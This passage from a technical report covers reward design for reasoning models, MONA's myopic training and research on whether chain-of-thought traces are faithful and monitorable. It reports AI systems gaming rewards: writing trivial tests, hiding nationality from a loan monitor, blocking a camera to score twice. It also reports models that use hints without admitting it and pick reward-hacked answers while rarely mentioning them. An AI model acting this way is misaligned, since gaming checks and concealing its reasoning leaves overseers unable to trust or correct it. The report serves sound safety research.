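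A developer can thus subtract $V_{k-1}$ instead of $b(x)$ from the final reward. The final reward averages $V_k$ over everything the policy might write after step $k$, so the step's average advantage is $V_k-V_{k-1}$. Giving each step its own advantage removes the luck of later steps from that step's credit.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm for training reasoning models, works without any model of values. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

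$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO, as used to train DeepSeek-R1, gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. According to *InT*, training can therefore discourage correct steps in traces that fail and reinforce spurious ones in traces that succeed.

### Three traces

Suppose a weak policy must add the even numbers from 2 to 20, which total 110, and that it solves this problem half the time. It writes three traces of four steps. The first step is the same in each: the sum equals the count of the numbers times their average. The remaining steps are shown below, with invented values.

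| Trace | Step 2: the count | Step 3: the average | Step 4: the product | Value before step 1 and after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 10 × 11 = 110 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 11 × 11 = 110 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 1 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 10 × 11 = 100 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0 |

Trace A is sound. Trace B counts one number too many and then multiplies wrongly (11 × 11 is 121), but the two errors cancel. Trace C's only mistake is in the last step.

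With an answer checker, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +0.71 each and C one of −1.41. The correct count of 10 appears in both A and C, so it gets a net push of −0.71, while the wrong count of 11 gets +0.71. This update therefore makes the wrong count more likely, but only by chance. The correct count leads to the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong count only 20%, so a larger group of samples would usually reverse the effect.

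Progress scores get the direction right with the same three samples:

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The correct count scores 0.1 both times it appears, the wrong count scores −0.4, and C's failure is attributed to the faulty multiplication. But the highest score in the table, 0.7, goes to a false line, "11 × 11 = 110", because it raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 1.

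Accurate values take a lot of compute to estimate, so some methods use rougher evidence about where a trace went right or wrong. *Know When to Stop* looks for candidate answers inside a trace and compares each with the reference answer. These comparisons take little compute and indicate where reconsidering an answer helped or hurt.

Process rewards and preference scores rank whole traces differently. Suppose a preference model scores trace B at 1.8 and trace A at 1.2, perhaps because B is better written. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people will prefer B 65% of the time.

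| Signal | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tie, C last |
| Total progress | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A and B tie, C last |
| Mean step validity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | A, then C, then B |
| Preference reward | 1.2 | 1.8 | not scored | B above A |

Only the step-validity reward ranks the sound trace, A, above all the others. If the policy had sampled just A and B, the answer checker would have given them equal scores and GRPO would have had nothing to learn from, while a validity reward would still have scored A higher. The validity reward also ranks C, which has the wrong answer, above B, which has the right one. A developer who only needs the answer to this problem will prefer B to C, but C's method is better for the next problem because it failed through a single slip.

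Adding the validity score to the outcome reward can produce the order A, B, C, depending on the weight $w$ given to validity. B earns $1+0.5w$ and C earns $0.75w$, so C overtakes B once $w$ exceeds 4.

### Rewards that cancel

Extra rewards for progress can teach an agent to collect the rewards without reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a few states. Every move loses the agent 1 point, and moves in the right direction earn a bonus of 3. Going forward and back again then yields 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this for ever.

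The remedy is to charge for the way back. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less and is usually 1 for language models. If a forward move gains 3 points of potential, moving back now loses them, so the model no longer gains by going in circles. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form. They proved that adding a bonus of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the potential.

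The proof is short for a reasoning trace. A state is the prompt plus the text so far, from $s_0$ (the prompt alone) to $s_n$ (the finished response). With $\gamma=1$, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$r(x,y)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_{k-1})\big]=r(x,y)+\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If all finished responses have a potential of zero, the total is $r(x,y)-\Phi(s_0)$. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the ranking of responses stays the same. It also doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, as shown in the earlier discussion of preference scores.

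For the general case, let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q$ turns it into the same equation for the shaped reward. The new quantity is therefore

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that this identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

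Progress scores have this form. If the potential of unfinished text is its value in the example, and the potential of a finished response is zero, trace A gets shaping rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.9. Adding the outcome reward of 1 to the last one gives trace A's progress scores: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

If a policy-gradient algorithm credits step $k$ with all the rewards from that step onwards, the shaped total is $r(x,y)-\Phi(s_{k-1})$. The potential $\Phi$ acts as a baseline that depends only on earlier text, so it can change how noisy the updates are but not their average. The noise affects how quickly the policy learns and what it has learned when training stops.

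This safety limits what the reward can teach. A and B have the same outcome, so they have the same total under any potential, and the reward cannot teach the policy to prefer sound reasoning to lucky reasoning in the long run. For the same reason, B keeps its lead of 0.6 over A if the final reward is the preference score.

Step-validity rewards don't cancel, because no later step subtracts the point that a valid step earns. The three traces therefore collect 4, 2 and 3 points. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential form may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the task. Such a reward isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. A developer who distrusts an answer checker that accepts trace B may want a reward that changes the best policy.

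### What breaks the cancellation

Shaping often goes wrong at the end of the trace. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, but no move follows the last one, so the final potential must be zero. Suppose a length limit cuts off trace C after its third step, when the value is 0.9. If the developer leaves the potential at 0.9, the trace ends with a total of 0.4 despite having no answer. Setting the final potential to zero gives it −0.5, the same as a wrong answer.

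Some researchers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves potentials in place at the end of an episode because they can affect the speed of learning more strongly. But if the potential is a preference model's score, the potential left at the end is a preference reward. A developer who adds the changes in that score to the reward from an answer check, through the score for the finished response, gives B 0.6 more than A.

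Adjusting the scores can also distort their sum. A developer might set negative progress scores to zero to avoid discouraging exploration. Trace A still gets 0.5, but B now gets 0.9, because its wrong count no longer lowers its total while its recovery still raises it. As in the bicycle problem, the policy gets more reward for making a mistake and repairing it than for making none.

Normalisation can give equally correct traces different total scores because of their length. If an algorithm subtracts the average step score from every step, much as GRPO subtracts the average response score from every response, a trace loses that average once per step. With an average of 0.04, a trace of eight steps loses 0.32 and a trace of four steps loses 0.16.

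Sources appear to disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training, relying on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee survives such changes. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the classical guarantee as one for fixed potentials. He says that in modern systems it holds only under certain conditions, and that stored experience, learned value models and reward normalisation can break it.

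The two positions are compatible because the 2012 result ties each potential to a specific time. When the policy leaves a state, the algorithm must subtract the same number it added when the policy arrived. If it adds 0.7, then updates the scorer and subtracts 0.5, a reward of 0.2 is left over. Language-model training can easily avoid this by scoring each finished trace in one pass with one version of the scorer.

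Mixing old and new traces is riskier. Suppose the scorer's estimate for the prompt was 0.5 when the policy wrote one correct trace and 0.8 when it later wrote another. Their totals are 0.5 and 0.2, so an algorithm that compares them will favour the older trace even though both are correct. If a value model is trained on such totals, its targets also change during training. Bahrpeyma considers the relation between adaptation speed and learning stability unresolved.

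*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that a method designed to preserve the best policy can alter it. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed the method, which converts any reward into a potential, and Behboudian and colleagues showed the flaw in 2022. Behboudian's group instead shrinks the extra reward over time, so that none of it influences the policy by the end of training.

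Finally, the cancellation only helps if the algorithm adds up the later scores. Suppose a learned value model rates trace B at 0.9 after the wrong count, when the correct value is 0.2. The wrong count then gets a progress score of +0.3, and the correct average after it gets −0.6. An algorithm that credits each step with only its own score will reinforce the error and discourage the valid step. If the algorithm instead credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, the wrong count gets 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.4, the same as with the correct values.

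That figure is still positive because this trace happened to end well. Adding up later scores protects against errors in the value model, but the result again depends on luck in the later steps. Using each step's own score avoids that dependence, though it requires the value model to be right.

### Adding up step scores

An algorithm such as GRPO needs one number per response, so a developer who has step scores must often combine them. If each score lies between 0 and 1, the usual rules respond as follows when the policy adds a step with score $q$:

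| Rule | Effect of the extra step | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Rises by $q$ | Write more steps |
| Mean | Rises if $q$ is above the current mean | Add safe steps and drop doubtful ones |
| Product | Shrinks unless $q$ is 1 | Write fewer steps |
| Minimum | Falls if $q$ is the new lowest score, and otherwise stays the same | Drop or disguise the weakest step |

The sum is the easiest to exploit. Trace B has two valid steps, so adding three harmless restatements of the problem raises its total to 5, more than the sound trace's 4. Scores that are never positive, such as those in conditional reward modelling, reverse the incentive and favour fewer steps.

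Using the mean limits the effect of padding, because B's mean stays below A's perfect score however many harmless steps are added. But five such steps raise B's mean from 0.5 to 0.78, above C's, even though both of B's errors remain.

*PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examines the product of the step probabilities, which Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions. Used as a training reward, the product pushes the policy towards fewer steps, since each additional probability makes it smaller. Four steps scored at 0.98 each give 0.92, while the same reasoning spread over eight gives 0.85. A policy can also gain by merging steps. Two lines scored at 0.9 each give 0.81, but a single line containing both might still score 0.9.

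Li and colleagues correct for length by taking the $t$-th root of the product for a trace of $t$ steps:

$$R=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t}q_k\Big)^{1/t}$$

Both traces in the example then score 0.98. But this is another kind of mean, so safe steps can again dilute an error. The team therefore multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the number of steps. With suitable settings, this factor rises to a peak and then falls as steps are added, so very short and very long traces both score lower. The combined method outperformed mainstream models on six sets of mathematics problems, but it requires the developer to decide in advance roughly how long a good trace should be.

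The minimum gives the policy no reward for padding, and it matches the idea that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. But it ignores the scores of all the other steps. B and C both score 0, although B has two errors and C has one. If the policy corrects only one of B's errors, the reward stays at 0, so training doesn't reinforce the correction.

### Dividing a fixed reward

Fixing the total reward in advance is one way to remove the incentive to collect points. *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal on an online forum, keeps the outcome reward and has a second model, the reviewer, divide it over the trace. The reviewer splits the trace into steps of any size and explains which steps contributed to the solution and which were irrelevant. Only tokens in the steps that contributed receive a reward.

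A variant edits the trace instead. If the second of three steps is a dead end, the policy trains on a version that goes from the first step to the third, with a sentence explaining why it skips the second approach.

The proposal mainly claims that this training would favour faithful reasoning without rewarding it directly. The reviewer sees the written trace but not the policy's internal state. If the trace reflects how the policy reached its answer, the reviewer can credit the steps that led there, and the policy learns efficiently. The policy learns less when the trace hides those steps, because the reviewer then credits the wrong ones. Faithful reasoning should therefore become more common over many updates. To guard against a single reviewer's mistakes, the proposal would use several models as reviewers and train only where they agree.

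Its answer to reward hacking is that fooling the reviewer cannot increase the reward, because the outcome alone determines the amount. This is true of a trace's total reward, but policy gradients act on tokens, so a phrase that attracts credit becomes more likely even if the total doesn't rise. A policy that writes "let me verify this" before a correct answer could learn to do so every time because reviewers tend to find the phrase useful. The shaping theorem doesn't prevent this, since each token gets its own share of the reward rather than the sum of all later shares.

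Trace C failed, so it earns an outcome reward of 0. This leaves nothing to divide among its steps, and the three good ones get no credit. The developer could subtract a baseline and ask the reviewer to assign the resulting penalty to the last step, but the proposal doesn't develop this idea. The proposal is still theoretical, with experiments planned on mathematical word problems.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* tests a related method. It starts from GRPO's advantages and reduces the credit for tokens whose probability shifts strongly when the model is given inside information about the outcome. It then rescales the rest so that the total credit and its sign stay as the answer checker determined. On mathematics problems with long traces, the method consistently beat GRPO with the same number of updates. Moderate reductions worked best, and stronger ones made training unstable. Redistributing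 a fixed amount of credit can therefore improve learning, but this method uses a formula instead of a reviewer, and its accuracy gains don't show whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

### Judging steps without waiting for the outcome

Step scores can also replace the outcome reward. Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argues for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. For long-range forecasts or policy decisions, outcomes may come decades too late to train on. When outcomes are available, a capable system may find it easier to manipulate the measurement than to do the job. In Ought's example of a system that advises a business, a developer could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor before the results are known, instead of training it on later profits.

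Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method and tested it. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define it, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval changes what the policy maximises when it chooses an action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\text{ordinary: }\max_a\; r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad\text{MONA: }\max_a\; r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

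Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state, which it learns from what happens later. MONA replaces that value with approval $r^A$, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer looks far ahead, but each step is trained without any reward from later steps. A step is usually larger than a line of reasoning and ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment.

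MONA scores individual steps by human-style judgement of their merit, rather than by checking their correctness or measuring their effect on the result. It therefore doesn't fit the usual contrast between rewarding reasoning and rewarding what people prefer. It belongs with preferences between steps, a rare category in the table at the start of this report. Ordinary RLHF on a single reply has the same form, with the whole reply as one step.

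The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action looks harmless and leads to reward only through a later one. The team built three settings where this can happen. In the two with language models, both methods received identical rewards and differed only in whether the later reward could influence the earlier step.

In the programming setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a task and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the Gemini model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

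The loan setting tested whether a policy would encode information in text in a way that a monitor would miss. The policy rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a policy that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its rewritten applications almost never triggered the monitor. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained policy's performance fell sharply, while the MONA policy's did not. The MONA policy scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

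The monitor did not cause the policy to hide the information. In one run the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the policy for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The last setting is a grid on which an agent must push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) uses the released data to confirm the contrast between the ordinary agent and MONA. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers intended in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and found that longer horizons made the exploit more likely.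 When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise they found one that gave good performance without the exploit.

### Is foresight enough?

MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. In a further test on the loan task, the team kept the one-step training but replaced the overseer's judgement with a measured outcome. They had a frozen copy of a model complete the task from each summary and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The hacking came back, as the policy encoded nationality in the tone of the summary and the frozen model picked it up.

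This result matters for progress scores, which are often based on sampled completions of the same kind. If an exploit raises the final reward, it also raises the value of the steps that set it up. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step scores derived from outcomes, including those produced by several automatic labelling methods. Their requirement is stricter than process supervision as Lightman and colleagues define it, which allows a step's score to come from any source and later rewards to flow back to that step.

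An overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to varying degrees. The strictest overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A more permissive one predicts whether the action will be useful to the agent, which is how the team interprets the approval in its main experiments. Delegating the prediction to a market or a stronger model allows more strategies, but the delegate may correctly predict that an exploit will succeed and recommend it without identifying it as an exploit. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

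Training an agent purely on human judgement limits its capability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on human foresight would probably not have learned it. Go has a perfect final reward, so giving up such moves would have brought no benefit. Where the final reward is unreliable, nobody can tell whether a strange strategy is brilliant or an exploit, so giving up both may be worthwhile. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still detect and correct most of their exploits.

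Ought acknowledges that the same problem arises commercially. A developer can almost always score better on any single measure by optimising the whole system for it, and systems built this way have mostly won out in the history of machine learning. A method that scores lower will have trouble competing until the measure visibly fails.

Foresight also does not prevent some forms of reward hacking. MONA removes the incentive to set up a later exploit, but training still rewards a policy for making its current step look better than it is. Examples include sycophancy in a single reply and code that lists the expected output for each test. The developer must choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them and no single step can do serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are easier to detect than those spread over several steps, though they call this a pragmatic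 argument.

Another objection concerns the policy rather than the overseer. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Richard Ngo has questioned the value of myopic training because a model may learn to plan on its own regardless of the training horizon. They accept that MONA does not rule this out, because a model with lasting goals could pursue exploits that its training never rewarded.

It is also unclear whether a learned overseer would be good enough. Heath replaced the exact approval in the grid setting with classifiers trained to recognise intended and exploitative behaviour. The best run showed no exploits, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the exploit, so the absence of exploits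 is weak evidence that the learned approval was safe.

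## Whether the written reasoning shows what the model did

Every signal based on a reasoning trace relies on the assumption that the text reflects how the model produces its answer. A process reward model can score only the steps that the policy writes. If the policy reached its answer in some other way, training on those scores may improve the written steps without changing the policy's method.

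The assumption can fail because the answer comes from $\pi(a\mid x,z)$, which depends on the prompt $x$ as well as the trace $z$. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the information that matters for the answer travels from the prompt through the trace, and unfaithful when it bypasses the trace. A model that has memorised 77 as the sum of the primes below 20 can write out a perfect list of those primes without using it to produce the answer.

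A step-validity scorer would rightly give that list full marks because every step is correct. Someone who wants a proof can check the text without caring where it came from. But a developer who uses step scores to improve how the policy reasons, or who reads traces to find out whether it cheated, needs the text to be faithful as well as valid.

Progress scores depend less on the assumption that the written reasoning shows what the model did, because they measure a text's effect on the policy, regardless of how a person would interpret it. If the policy can already answer from the prompt alone, the value starts close to 1, so no step can earn much. But a high progress score doesn't show that a step helped for the reason a reader would expect.

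### How researchers test a trace

Researchers have no complete, readable record of a model's computation to compare with its written reasoning, so they change something and check whether the reasoning or the answer responds as it should.

| Test | What researchers change | Expected result if the trace is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | They add a clue to the prompt that points to one answer | The trace mentions the clue whenever it sways the answer |
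| Early answering | They cut the trace short and ask for an answer | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | They put an error into one step and let the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Filler | They replace the trace with meaningless symbols | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | They reword the first part without changing its meaning | The answer stays the same |
| Unlearning | They train the model to lose the knowledge that a step uses | The answer changes |

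The planted-hint test covers only the influence that researchers added, so a model can pass it and still leave other influences out of its trace. Altering the trace shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the model uses the text as a reader would understand it. Unlearning changes the model itself, but it weakens only knowledge that the trace states, so the test would miss an influence that the trace leaves out.

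### Anthropic's hint study

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave the planted-hint test to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek-R1. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a correct hint and some with a deliberately wrong one. Neutral hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. More troubling ones included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The team first confirmed that the models were using the hints, then measured how often the models mentioned them in their traces.

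Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The unfaithful traces were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so a preference for short explanations doesn't account for the omissions. Faithfulness also tended to be lower on harder questions.

Anthropic then tested whether an outcome reward would raise the rate of mentions, since a policy that relies more on its trace might also write more of what matters in it. The team trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use its reasoning on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The rate at first rose by 63% of its starting level on MMLU and by 41% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

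A plateau makes sense because an outcome reward gives a trace no extra credit for mentioning everything that influenced the policy. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that training on checked answers can make traces easier to monitor. However, training with longer contexts may reduce this gain even when it improves performance, and training on excessively hard tasks adds almost nothing to it. The paper attributes the gain largely to narrower, more predictable reasoning, which is different from greater openness about what influenced the policy.

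In its last experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. They learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Step scores could catch some of these cases. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake or a gap, so a good enough step-validity scorer could find it. When the hint is right, though, every written step may be valid, leaving no error for the scorer to detect.

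The study was limited to artificial hints, models from two companies, and questions that models could answer without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic notes that on harder tasks a model may have to write down its real reasoning.

Later results also show how much the rate of acknowledgement depends on the setup. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining 32% or so, they acknowledged it in both, so the trace contained an acknowledgement in nearly 88% of cases.

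This is far above Anthropic's 25% and 39%. The models differ, and so may the researchers' methods for recognising an acknowledgement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, left planted hints out of their experiments because the results are sensitive to the choice of method. The gap between trace and answer matters for preference rewards because a rater or reward model that reads only the answer would have missed the acknowledgement in more than half of the cases.

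### What recovery from an altered step implies

If someone damages a step in a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read the step and repaired the damage. Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) looked at what models write after such a change. They used nine open-weight models and 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each correct trace at five points, from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. The same model then continued each altered trace eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations.

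Two of the alterations were harmless, either rewording the whole trace so far or adding a step written by another model. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were meant to mislead, with a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated trace.

The team counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. By this measure, most models recovered almost every time. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

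The models often reacted visibly. When one trace contained an invented rule about multiplying by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no" and returned to the equation in the problem. Expressions of doubt normally made up 15.3% of sentences, but they became much more frequent after noise or misleading text, then fell back to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from Wikipedia text more than tripled the average length of a trace.

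Doubt seems to help models recover. The team added "Wait" after each alteration on the logic problems. Adding it raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration was an unrelated trace inserted a tenth of the way through. The gain was small for most other alterations.

These reactions show that the models were reading the altered steps, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that a model ignores its written reasoning. An added-mistake test would still count the reasoning as unfaithful when a model corrects the mistake and reaches the same answer.

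Robustness is not evidence of faithfulness either. The models could already solve every problem, so they might have recovered by starting again, with the earlier steps contributing little. In another experiment, the team varied which model continued an altered trace, and robustness depended far more on which model finished the trace than on which began it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was robust on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 67.1% when it continued those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% when it continued the small model's traces.

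Rewording caused the most consistent fall in accuracy, even though it kept the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, while the other two wrote much longer ones.

An answer can therefore depend on features of the text that a reader would dismiss as style. This matters for developers who reward tidy steps, because if a scorer penalizes hesitation, as some coherence scores might, training could remove the words that help a model correct itself.

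### Training towards a faithfulness test

A developer can also turn a faithfulness test into a training signal. Sun, Wang and colleagues built FaithMATE to find out whether training towards one test improves performance on the others. For each question, the method samples several traces and scores them with a chosen test $f$. It then picks the best and the worst:

$$z_w=\arg\max_z f(z),\qquad z_l=\arg\min_z f(z)$$

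The policy trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, using test scores instead of human choices. In a second version, the policy learns to imitate only the best traces.

For most tests that alter the trace, the score is the fall in the probability of the original answer. If cutting a trace short lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the trace scores 0.6. Paraphrasing is the exception, since a faithful trace should then leave the probability unchanged. For unlearning, the score is the share of steps that the answer depends on:

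$$f_{\text{unlearn}}=\frac{\text{number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

The team trained three models of four to eight billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). They trained the models to do better on the four altered-trace tests and the unlearning test. A sixth measure checks whether the same words in the question drive both the trace and the answer. They used it only for evaluation because it takes too much compute to train on.

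Gains usually carried over between the two kinds of test. Training towards the unlearning score improved the other measures in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), after the team excluded one configuration on LogiQA. Training towards an altered-trace test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 (83%). Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable target, but the two success rates are almost the same.

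The size of the gains supports their conclusion better. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test improved the unlearning score 83% as much as training on that score directly, while training on added mistakes improved it only about a fifth as much. Training on the unlearning score produced 83% of the gain in early answering that direct training did, and 86% of the gain in the filler test, averaged over both sets of questions.

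Altered-trace tests agreed less with one another. Training on one improved the result on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, but training on the added-mistake test worsened the result on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 cases. The added-mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer when its trace changes, and the simplest way to score well may be to become sensitive to every change, including harmless ones.

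Merging two trained models produced a similar trade-off. The team combined the parameter changes from a Llama model trained on early answering with those from one trained on the filler test. The merged model scored 0.38 on early answering, up from 0.12 for the original and well above either trained model alone. But its paraphrase score moved from −0.022 to −0.040, further from the ideal of zero.

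Training for faithfulness usually did not reduce accuracy, which rose on OpenBookQA and barely changed on average on LogiQA. One question asked for a good way to improve health and included the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, the model chose a spa trip but wrote in its trace that spas are mainly about appearance or stress relief. After training, it connected the spa trip to rest in its trace. Most of the gains on several tests came from better agreement of this kind between trace and answer. This agreement makes the trace more useful to a reader, although a model can also write a fitting justification for an answer it reached some other way.

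The unlearning score can also be substantial when it should be low. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues found this when they had models unlearn irrelevant knowledge or text with shuffled words as controls. Some answers must therefore change because unlearning disturbs the model generally. A policy trained on this score might become easier to disturb rather than more faithful.

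Sun, Wang and colleagues also say the method is hard to extend to mathematics and code, because making a model unlearn a number or an operator can disrupt the same operation in unrelated problems. Most of the tests are also too slow to score new traces during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't easily combine the unlearning score with the step-validity rewards described earlier, which work best in mathematics.

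*Making LLMs Say What They Think* makes a more direct comparison. It uses interpretability tools, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, to identify the strategy behind an answer. It then measures how well the written reasoning matches that strategy and improves the match. The method depends on the accuracy of the tools, and the paper tests it on three tasks.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

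A trace that helps produce an answer should also help an observer predict it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure of information is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the traces $z$ and outputs $y$ that a policy writes in response to one prompt, it is

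$$I(z;y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y)}\right]$$

In the primes example, this quantity can be larger for a trace with the wrong list and answer than for a correct one. The correct list raises the chance of answering 77 from 0.625 to 0.875, so a trace with that list and the answer 77 contributes $\log(0.875/0.625)\approx 0.34$. Suppose the policy answers 78 only after the list that includes 1. That list then raises the chance of answering 78 from about 0.29 to 0.875, so a trace with that list and the answer 78 contributes $\log(0.875/0.29)\approx 1.10$.

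The wrong trace contributes more to the mutual information because it predicts an answer that was less likely beforehand. Mutual information doesn't measure correctness, so it can't replace an answer check or a step-validity score. But it needs no labels, and because no monitor supplies the reward, the policy isn't trained to satisfy a particular one.

Bakker and Anwar first tried the objective on three models whose earlier training had made their traces harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its traces, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

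They then trained models without such damage. Monitors that read the traces became better at predicting unsafe responses, and so did probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The traces also became more relevant to the final answers and, across all settings, more consistent with the outputs.

A trace can be informative but hard to read. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that monitoring requires some mutual information between trace and output, but that this is not sufficient. A monitor may fail to extract the information, or may extract it and still misjudge the behaviour. A developer who uses this reward therefore still needs to check whether people and monitors can interpret the resulting traces.

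### What training pressure does to candour

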